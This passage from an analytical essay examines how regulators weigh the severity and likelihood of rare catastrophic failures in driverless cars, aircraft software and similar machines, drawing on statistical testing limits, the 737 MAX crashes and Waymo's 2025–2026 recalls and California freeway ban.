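where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss it would cause. If the precaution only makes the accident less likely, P has to be the reduction in probability.

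For example, a robotaxi company could add a check that locates an injured pedestrian before the car moves again. Suppose that without the check there is a 5 percent chance each year that a car in the fleet drags somebody, and that the loss would be $10 million. P × L is then $500,000 a year. If the check always works and costs $100,000 a year, the company is negligent to leave it out, even though its cars are ten times safer than human drivers overall.

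So Koopman's appeal to negligence still relies on multiplying severity by likelihood. Hand's formula applies the product to one precaution at a time, while a positive risk balance applies it to the whole machine, and a machine can pass the second test and fail the first. The formula doesn't account for fairness. When a company skips a precaution, it avoids the burden (B) and a stranger suffers the loss (L), which is the kind of exchange Hansson objects to. In practice, courts usually ask juries what a reasonable person would have done, so juries can consider more than the arithmetic.

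Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim both to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads in Great Britain safer overall than they would be without the vehicles. Even legality depends partly on likelihood, since the Act counts a vehicle as travelling legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low.

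The principles are still a draft. The government published them for consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026) on 17 June 2026. According to *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a summary by the law firm CMS, there are ten principles and the consultation closed on 9 September. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final statement to go to Parliament in 2027.

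Whether the machine that fails on one trip in a thousand passes depends on how the standard is worded. If the standard is an average rate, the machine just passes, because its total is slightly lower than that of careful drivers. If the standard is how a careful and competent person would drive, a machine that drove on through dense fog and injured someone every 250 trips would fail, however good its average, because a person who couldn't see would slow down or stop. The draft seems closer to this second reading, because it builds on behaviours. The ministerial statement *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* groups these behaviours under five themes, including anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions.

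### How safe people want the machines to be

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various rates of traffic deaths. Some judged self-driving cars and others judged human-driven ones. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for the same share of people to accept the risk. Half the respondents found the risk broadly acceptable only when it was about a hundred times lower than the current traffic risk.

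Waymo's taxis crash about a third as often as human drivers. That would not meet even the lower demand, although Liu and colleagues asked about deaths, not crashes.

*How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) traces such demands partly to how people see themselves. It reports three studies with 4,566 participants in total. Many people are wary of leaving decisions to algorithms, and many believe they drive better than average. Someone who thinks she has half the average crash rate will want a car at least twice as safe as the average driver before she lets it drive. Her demand follows from her belief, but most drivers can't be that much better than average.

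A regulator could discount overconfidence as a reason without dismissing the surveys. Overconfidence affects a driver's choice about her own car, but it doesn't explain why a pedestrian, whose driving skill is irrelevant, might want more from a machine that puts her at risk and earns money for a company. The surveys also measure what people say about a technology few of them have used. Koopman cites polling from early 2025 in which most people still feared self-driving cars, but a regulator couldn't use fear of riding in one as a numerical limit.

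### One large accident or many small ones

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) reviews studies from psychology, economics and decision science in which people judged risks to groups. It finds more evidence against than for the idea that people consider one accident with 100 deaths worse than 100 accidents with one death each. This makes it harder to defend limits that tighten sharply with the size of an accident, such as the former Dutch criterion.

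An aversion to catastrophes can conflict with fairness. Suppose a town of 100 people must choose between two machines. One will certainly kill one resident, chosen at random. The other has a 1 in 100 chance of killing everybody and otherwise harms nobody. With either machine, each resident has a 1 percent chance of dying, and the expected number of deaths is one. Someone who wants to avoid catastrophes prefers the first machine. Someone who dislikes sacrificing one person for the rest might prefer the second, because all the residents either live or die together. A regulator who strictly limits large accidents may therefore be choosing the less equal outcome.

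Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) argue in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* that no formula based on the number of deaths can predict how much alarm an accident will cause. People treat an accident as a signal of what else might happen. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm, because people understand trains and know that they sometimes crash. A small accident at a new kind of plant can cause an uproar if it suggests that the operators don't understand the plant.

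It can be quite sensible to react more strongly when a driverless car makes a terrible mistake than when a human driver does, because every car with the same software might do the same, while the public learns about only one driver from a person's mistake.

### What one crash cost Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her and stopped. It then lost track of her and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Koopman and Widen report that the company tried to portray the crash as an unforeseeable freak event. They reply that a car that has just hit somebody should locate that person before it moves.

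The woman survived, so a table of expected harm would record one serious injury. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) puts her settlement at roughly $10 million. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash and later fined the company, having concluded that it was not fully truthful about what happened. General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, closed it in December 2024.

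The crash didn't cause all of that loss. General Motors blamed growing competition among robotaxi companies and the time and money it would need to expand the business. Much of the regulators' anger was about the company's account of the crash, which no safety engineer could have included in the severity of a dragging. A Tesla case was similar. In August 2025 the company lost $243 million over a Florida crash that killed one person and severely injured another while its Autopilot was on. According to Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42.5 million. Nearly all the rest of the $243 million was punitive damages, which courts award for a defendant's conduct.

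Even someone who cares only about deaths has a good reason to count such reactions as part of severity. Suppose a fleet prevents 20 deaths a year, but each year there is a 2 percent chance of a shocking crash that kills one person and keeps the fleet off the road for three years. The crash itself adds 0.02 expected deaths a year, while the suspension adds 0.02 × 20 × 3 = 1.2, which is 60 times as many. A company that ignored the suspension would spend far too little on preventing the crash.

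The regulator is in a different position, because the suspension is her decision. She can't treat it as a fixed consequence of the crash, because she could instead restrict the cars for a week, or only at night, while engineers fix the fault. If the crash shows that the software is more dangerous than anyone thought, she should raise her estimate of the likelihood of further crashes. If she also adds the public's alarm to the severity, she could count the same information twice.

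People's fear is still a harm. Some will stop walking to the shops, and an analyst can include those lost trips as long as she lists them separately from deaths and injuries. But publicity is a bad measure of how serious an injury is. If severity rose with the number of headlines, a company could lower a crash's severity score by hiding the video. Victims the newspapers ignored would also count for less, and the people who get the least attention are often the ones Hansson's condition is supposed to protect.

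## Can the likelihood of a rare catastrophe be known?

The examples so far took likelihoods as given, but a regulator has to estimate them, whichever approach she prefers. She needs them to compare total harm, to enforce a ceiling, and to work out whether a pedestrian's prospects have improved. Even someone who refuses to risk ruin has to distinguish realistic threats from far-fetched ones.

### What a clean record shows

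The obvious way to estimate the likelihood is to run the machine and count its failures. For a rare catastrophe, the count will usually be zero. This limits how high the rate can plausibly be, but it doesn't mean the rate is zero.

Suppose the machine fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that a clean record doesn't make implausible, set this chance at 5 percent:

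(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is a 95 percent upper bound. If the real probability were higher, more than 95 percent of test runs this long would include at least one failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons, who may have a perfect record only because they have done few operations. A surgeon who has performed a new operation 60 times without a disaster can rule out a risk above about 1 in 20, but not a lower one.

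The same rule works for hours of running. The table applies it to the FAA's three strictest ceilings.

| Ceiling | Failure-free hours needed | One machine | 1,000 machines running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

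Regulators derived the last ceiling from an accident rate, without asking whether anyone could test for it. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) at NASA calculated how long testers would wait to see a failure in a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single computer would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 computers the wait would still be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli note that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

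A regulator who multiplies severity by 3/n is using an upper bound on the failure rate, not a best estimate. She treats every new machine as if it failed at the highest rate its record allows, then compares that rate with the average rate for people, which she knows quite well. She could reject a very good machine just because it was new. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes this objection and recommends a candid estimate instead of a conservative one, combining the clean record with whatever else the analyst knows.

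Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, looked at how much that helps. They first imagine an assessor who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their analysis, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After running for 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000 and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running for another million. An assessor who tests it for only 1,000 hours and then claims it will run for a million must, in effect, have believed the claim before the test began.

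The developers' good record would give her only limited reason to believe it. Even if a company's last ten programs all met the target, the same kind of reasoning leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next one won't. And usually nobody knows whether the first ten really did meet such a strict target.

### Debugging and backups

When a program fails, developers find the fault and fix it, so perhaps they could measure how quickly the program improves and project the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with six experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent as testers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target for a flight computer, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

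Frequent bugs show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it helps less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they report that some old programs reach a point where the next repair is as likely to make the program worse as better.

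Adding backup versions of a program doesn't settle how likely a disaster is, because some inputs are harder than others and separate teams tend to get the same ones wrong. If three teams each write a version and the computer follows the majority, two versions must fail together to cause a disaster. If each version failed independently once in 100,000 hours, the combined rate would be about three in 10 billion per hour. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict.

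Testing for independence runs into the same problem, because joint failures may be too rare to observe. If the versions fail together once in 10 million hours, engineers could run them for a century without seeing it happen. They might then conclude that the failures were independent and claim a rate hundreds of times too low.

These results are about particular targets and kinds of machine. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing would be enough to reach their flight-computer target. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second gets no such advantage. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, finds at least one meaningful case where analysts can measure software reliability, though he doubts they can do so everywhere. He warns that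 engineers who merely follow a standard in such a case may miss chances to reduce the risk.

### How many miles?

Driverless cars have an easier target than airliners, because human drivers kill people much more often than aircraft systems do. Kalra and Paddock use a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in *Driving to Safety* (2016). By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

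One death along the way raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with a death rate like that of human drivers would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles to estimate that rate to within 20 percent, a distance over which 96 deaths would be expected. Injuries are much easier to measure because human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show a rate as low as theirs.

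Showing a modest improvement is harder than showing equality. According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), RAND estimated that demonstrating 20 percent fewer deaths would take 5 billion miles. Over that distance, a car that really was 20 percent safer would have only about an even chance of passing the test. It would need about 11 billion miles for an 80 percent chance.

A large improvement can be shown in far fewer miles. Suppose an automated car causes 80 percent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers do. In 578 million miles it would cause 1.3 deaths on average, with about an 87 percent chance of causing no more than two, few enough to show that it is safer than human drivers. *Automated Driving System Safety* argues for this kind of small-number calculation because the bell curve used to calculate the larger figures is inaccurate when there are very few crashes.

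Waymo's published safety data covered 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. Even with no deaths, a record of that length could rule out only death rates above 2.4 per 100 million miles, about twice the national rate. At least one crash involving a Waymo car has been fatal. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo taxi, and killed someone in another car. The national rate includes deaths in crashes involving blameless drivers, so this death should count in the comparison too, though that seems harsh.

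The evidence on deaths is still thin, although the evidence on injuries is already strong. An analyst could estimate deaths from injuries by assuming that the proportion of injuries that are fatal stays the same. That is reasonable if the machine has fewer crashes of every kind. It could be badly wrong if the machine avoids thousands of minor collisions but drives into people at full speed in some rare condition, as a small failure region could cause it to do.

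### New software, old evidence

A driverless car's software also changes as the fleet accumulates miles. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks. No version would drive more than 12 million miles before being replaced. Even if no one died in those miles, the upper bound on that version's death rate would be 25 deaths per 100 million miles, 23 times the national rate.

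Discarding all the earlier miles seems too strict, since most of the program is probably unchanged, but keeping them all assumes that the update did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do, and that the only direct evidence of a good one is a long run without a failure afterwards.

Conservative Bayesian inference falls between these extremes. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning requires an assessor to state how likely she thinks every possible failure rate is, which hardly anyone can do honestly. In the conservative version, she states only what she can defend, and the assessment then uses the most pessimistic complete set of beliefs that fits her statement and the test record.

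For example, suppose she is 90 percent confident that a simple program contains no dangerous fault, and has no view about how bad a fault would be. The program then runs without failing, and the table gives the chance that it will continue to do so.

| Further running | Assessor who knows nothing | Worst case with 90 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| As long as the clean record | 50% | 97% |
| 10 times as long | 9% | 93% |
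| 1,000 times as long | 0.1% | 90% |

The improvement is large, but in the bottom row nearly all of it comes from her initial belief. Nobody could be 90 percent confident that a driving system has no dangerous fault, so for cars she would need a weaker claim, such as confidence that the failure rate is below some target.

In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to software updates. They found that an assessor can become overconfident if she starts with her beliefs about the old version and then tests the new one, even when she is certain that the new version is at least as reliable.

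For example, an engineer might think a program is equally likely to be nearly flawless or to fail once in 1,000 hours. If it is the bad version, an update will reduce its failures to one in 100,000 hours. The updated program then runs for 10,000 hours without failing. If she reasons from her old beliefs, she will be almost certain that it's nearly flawless, because a program that failed once in 1,000 hours would almost never run that long without failing. But the update made the fault rarer and therefore harder to detect. The improved bad version would run that long without failing about 90 percent of the time, so the chance that she has it is still a little under half.

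### Making rare events happen more often

Simulation can supply miles faster than any fleet, but most miles in an ordinary simulation are uneventful. *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes training the simulated cars around a driverless one to make hazardous moves when those moves were most likely to cause a crash. It reports that this made testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster.

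Such hostile traffic would make the crash rate far too high, so the simulator has to correct for it, using a method called importance sampling. Suppose real drivers cut in dangerously once every 100,000 miles, and the car crashes on one in 50 of those occasions. Its real crash rate is one in 5 million miles. If the simulated drivers cut in 1,000 times as often, the car will crash about once every 5,000 miles. The simulator counts each of these as a thousandth of a crash, which gives the real rate. Observing 100 crashes then takes about 500,000 simulated miles instead of 500 million.

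Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, base a test for outside assessors on this method. It treats the car as a black box, so the company needn't reveal its software. They add a separate test, similar to a human driving test, of basic skills such as following another car and responding when one cuts in. They do so partly because a study found that over 90 percent of driverless-car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. That finding is a useful warning against testing only unusual events. But because most driving happens in ordinary conditions, most crashes could happen there even if unusual conditions were much more dangerous per mile.

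The weighting removes the bias that the hostile drivers introduce, but it can't correct an inaccurate model of real traffic. If people actually cut in five times as often as the simulator assumes, the estimated crash rate from cut-ins will be a fifth of the true rate, however many miles the analyst simulates. And if the simulator can't produce a child on a sled, importance sampling won't add one, because it only raises the frequency of events the simulator can already produce. Liu and colleagues accept that their results require a faithful model of the physical surroundings and human behaviour.

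Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, also note that once faster computers had made very long tests possible, the weak point became the test equipment and the program that decides whether each result is correct. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed ways to reduce road testing for driver assistance and automated driving. They found that all of them had gaps and none could fully replace road testing.

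### When the argument itself is wrong

When a failure rate is too low to measure by testing, engineers rely on argument instead. They multiply the failure rates of parts, prove properties of the design, or appeal to a theory. The resulting estimate can be as low as one in a billion, but there is always some chance that the argument contains a mistake.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

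P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of error adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, so the total chance is about one in a million, a thousand times the argument's figure. Refining the calculation to give one in a trillion would make almost no difference to the total. Checking the argument would help more, as would finding a second one that doesn't share its assumptions.

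If the engineers' estimate of one in a billion is mistaken, the real risk could be lower by at most one in a billion, but it could be higher by far more, so the possible errors don't cancel out.

P(X given not A) is hard to choose because somebody has to guess how likely the catastrophe is if the experts are wrong. Littlewood and Strigini mention a cautious approach, which treats failure as certain whenever an assumption is false. If the chance of a false assumption is 1 in 1,000, this gives a failure probability of about 1 in 1,000, however good the rest of the analysis is. Applied everywhere, this approach would make almost any complex machine look unacceptable.

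Experience can rule out some of these guesses. Suppose each of an airliner's 100 assumed catastrophic conditions had a one in a million chance of occurring per flight hour. Airliners would then crash about once every 10,000 flight hours from those causes alone, but they crash far less often than that. Most of the safety arguments for airliners must therefore be sound, or wrong in ways that do little harm. A new kind of machine has no such history, so it deserves more suspicion than a familiar one with the same estimated likelihood of catastrophe.

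### The pilots who were supposed to respond

The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a false reading from that one could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly in ordinary flight.

Boeing's engineers classed an unwanted activation of MCAS on the 737 MAX as major in normal flight, which allows one failure in 100,000 hours, and as hazardous in extreme manoeuvres, which allows one in 10 million. They assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Without that assumption, the failure would have been classed as catastrophic. The limit would then have been one in a billion hours, and the rule against single failures would have forbidden a design that depended on one sensor. The mistake about how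 pilots behave lowered the severity rating, which permitted a much higher likelihood of failure.

Boeing had evidence against its assumption about how pilots would respond. The US House committee's final report on the 737 MAX (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots responded when the automation moved the nose when it should not have, but had left out the other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time.

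On 29 October 2018 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. The crew pulled the nose back up more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault and landed safely after switching off the motor that MCAS controlled.

The FAA reminded pilots of the procedure. In December it estimated that, without a change to the software, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet. According to Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, the estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within 10 seconds. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote MCAS.

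By the FAA's own estimate, that decision looks less reckless than it does in hindsight. The 15 crashes were for an eventual fleet of about 4,800 aircraft, and fewer than 400 were in service. If each aircraft would fly for 30 years, the estimate implied a roughly 1 percent chance of a crash in the next three months. On 10 March 2019, just over three months later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another false reading, killing 157 people. The FAA may have been very unlucky, but its estimate was more likely too low. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor at first, as the procedure required, and still couldn't recover.

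By then the aircraft had been in service for less than 22 months. Even if 400 of them had flown day and night throughout, they would have flown only about 6.3 million hours. Two crashes in 6.3 million hours is over 300 times the catastrophic ceiling, and the real rate was higher because the aircraft flew much less than that.

A simple sensitivity check would have shown how much the estimated crash rate depended on crews recovering. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor fault triggers MCAS once in a million hours. If 1 crew in 100 fails to recover, there is one crash every 100 million hours. If half of them fail, there is one every 2 million hours, which is 50 times the rate with the same sensor. Littlewood and Strigini had recommended such checks in 1993, along with worst-case analyses, for any risk assessment that relies on uncertain computer reliability.

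*Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (Leveson, 2019) found similar assumptions in the official assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk military helicopter. The assessors rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, because the helicopter had backup hardware and the developers had written the software carefully. Neither precaution corrects a mistaken specification. Leveson and her colleagues applied her own method of hazard analysis and found realistic scenarios for every failure that the assessors had dismissed as improbable.

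The assessors had rated some failures as unlikely without considering several of the ways they could occur. This doesn't prove that the ratings were wrong, because a realistic scenario doesn't show how often a failure would happen. Leveson also has an interest in showing that her method works.

### What evidence would be enough

How much evidence a regulator needs depends on the failure rate she has to establish. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that people credited them with a universal limit on the reliability anyone could demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, when they had only shown how each kind of evidence becomes insufficient. Still, a modest target is often best. Under British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s, safety-critical software was never assumed to fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A tester could support that figure with 30,000 realistic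 trials, and a separate safety system could provide the remaining protection. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, likewise want engineers to choose designs they can analyse, with few interacting parts.

A regulator can also measure the steps towards a catastrophe separately. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, recommends estimating the chance of events that have never happened from near misses, tests and experience with similar systems. Her example is the 2010 oil-well disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, where the crew had ignored several near misses because none had ended badly. Suppose a driverless car loses sight of a pedestrian once in 10,000 hours, a rate the regulator could soon learn from the car's records. If 300 staged repetitions on a track all end safely, the chance that such a lapse leads to a serious injury is probably below 1 percent. The rate of serious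 injury from that cause would then probably be below about one in a million hours, and the regulator would not need a million hours of driving to estimate it. The staged lapses must resemble real ones, however, and the failures Boeing staged in its simulator tests did not.

If the remaining uncertainty is about the machine as a whole, a company can expand its use in steps. *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how much further operation a clean record supports. With the assessor's 90 percent confidence from earlier, each doubling of the record has at least a 97 percent chance of passing without meeting the fault. However long the company continues, the total chance of meeting the fault can't exceed the 10 percent she gave it at the start. Small steps can't reduce that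 total, but they can ensure that fewer machines are running if the fault appears, as long as the company then stops to fix it.

Sometimes every plausible figure leads to the same decision, as with Sunstein's $100 million safety rule. Suppose a machine saves 20 lives per million trips by preventing ordinary accidents but could also have a rare failure that would kill 50 people at once. After 10 million trips without such a failure, the upper bound is 0.3 failures, or 15 expected deaths, per million trips. Even at that rate, the machine would save more people than it killed, so someone who judges by total deaths can accept it.

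If S is the number of deaths in the catastrophe and B is the number of lives saved per trip, the clean record has to be longer than

n = 3 × S / B

The number of trips without a catastrophe needed as evidence grows in proportion to the severity of the failure. For a failure that would kill 500 people, the machine would need 75 million such trips instead of 7.5 million. A machine that could kill a million people would need 150 billion, and nobody could responsibly collect that evidence by running it.

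## Does the failure region stay small and separate?

A clean record is evidence about next year only if next year's trips and software resemble this year's. The same condition applies to weighing the many situations a machine handles well against the few it handles badly. A machine can do far worse than people in those few situations, its failure region, and still lower total harm, as long as they stay rare. So somebody has to know which situations are in the region, keep the machine out of them, and notice if the region changes.

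Waymo's driverless taxis are probably the best real-world example. The company has a long and mostly excellent safety record, and it has had to tell regulators in some detail about situations its cars handled badly.

### Drawing a line around the failures

A driverless car's operating domain might be the city streets of Phoenix, at up to 45 miles an hour, in anything short of heavy rain. The company chooses the domain, and a regulator may narrow it, but engineers have to discover the failure region. If the whole region lies outside the domain and the car stays inside the domain, the region's only effect is lost trips. Any part of the region inside the domain adds to the residual risk.

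A domain is only useful if somebody can check its limits. A company can keep cars off freeways with a map and away from storms with a weather forecast. But a rule against entering lanes that a road crew has closed doesn't help a car that fails to recognise closed lanes, because following the rule requires recognising them. The company then has to exclude a larger category that it can recognise, such as all freeways, and give up many trips that would have gone well.

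ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work perfectly while the software misreads its picture. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car meets a red light and stops | The car meets deep water on a fast road and drives on, after an accident has revealed the problem |
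| Unknown | Someone carries a large mirror across the road, and the car happens to stop | A child on a sled crosses the road, and the car doesn't brake |

Engineers look for unknown hazardous scenarios through testing and road driving, then change the car or restrict the conditions in which it operates. ISO 21448 requires evidence that the remaining risk is low enough to accept, but it doesn't require engineers to find every hazardous scenario.

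An analyst can give each scenario she knows about its own severity and likelihood, but unknown scenarios add nothing to her total unless she makes an allowance for them, as Kaplan and Garrick do with their "other" category. An update can also make a self-driving car mishandle a scenario it used to handle well, and the engineers may not find out until it happens on the road.

### A good record on city streets

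Waymo reports that by the end of March 2026 its taxis had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver, with 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. Its figures to the end of June are 271.3 million miles and 95 percent fewer such crashes, or about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. Luck could partly explain a count of three, but even the top of a 95 percent confidence interval is about nine crashes, which is 85 percent fewer than human drivers would have had.

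These are the company's own figures, though they rest on crash reports that anyone can download. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurers' research institute IIHS, provides an independent check. It reported the 68 percent reduction in police-reportable crashes mentioned earlier, and also found 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries, close to Waymo's figure of 82 percent.

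The study has several limits. Companies reported even trivial bumps, so the researchers had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They kept only 22 percent of the 736 crashes they considered across all companies. Results also varied by city, with 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where there was little data. IIHS president David Harkey considers current data collection too weak to monitor a large expansion continuously.

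The dates matter more for the failure region, though, because the study ends in 2024 and Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. Waymo's own comparison doesn't fill this gap, because its human benchmark excludes freeways. A car at 65 miles an hour has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25, and a lane closure on a freeway looks very different from one on a city street. The 95 percent figure is therefore very weak evidence about freeways, even though it is strong evidence about city driving.

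Neither comparison would register most of the failures that led to Waymo's recalls anyway, because they didn't end in crashes.

### Five recalls in a year

A company usually carries out a recall of driverless taxis by sending out new software or changing where the cars may go, without bringing them into a garage. It reports the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Five of Waymo's recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 concerned situations its cars had handled badly.

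| Failure | Recall | Vehicles | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | Filed 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 traffic citations, no collisions |
| Driving into floodwater on faster roads | Filed 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Creek swept away one empty car |
| Entering freeway construction zones | Decided 8 June 2026 | 3,871 | At least 13 entries |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | Filed 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 entries, no collisions |
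| Disobeying an officer's hand signals | Filed 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | One collision |

Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. The company explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a stopped school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the red lights were still flashing. The hazard came from combining a sensible rule against blocking buses with a new prediction method that was presumably meant as an improvement.

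Austin's school district listed 19 violations by Waymo cars, including one in which a student was still in the road, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The danger is that children run out from behind vehicles. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo reported minor injuries.

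In the flood failure, the car detected the hazard but responded wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty taxi in San Antonio came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and kept going. Salado Creek carried it away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WSOC-TV's *Recall alert* (2026). Also on 20 April, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads that might flood. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) calls this a change to the "approved scope of operation", which in practice means a smaller operating domain. This was an interim remedy while Waymo worked on a permanent one.

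The hand-signal failure is harder to isolate because it depended on a sequence of events. An officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from view. When the junction looked clear, the car moved off without permission and hit another vehicle, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the filings in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Waymo could not have predicted this sequence from a map or weather forecast.

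### California closes the freeways

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway roadworks, and five did the same on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or did both. Waymo stopped freeway rides, updated the software and began to resume the rides on 25 June.

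Between 1 October and 6 November, eight more cars entered closed lanes. Waymo tightened its limits on 6 November, and three days later another three cars drove into a coned-off work area, Tiền Phong reports.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo's cars from all freeways in the state. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept driving into places where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026). Two incidents led to the order, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026): on 5 November three cars entered a construction zone, and on 6 November one tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo replied that the construction-zone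 events had caused no injuries or collisions, and it also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

Someone who judges by total harm could call the ban an overreaction. Waymo's cars had entered closed lanes at least 24 times that year without a reported injury. Human drivers also enter roadworks by mistake, and no state bans them all from its freeways for it. If Waymo's cars are safer than people on freeways, every trip that moves to a human driver adds a little risk. The company described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents", according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

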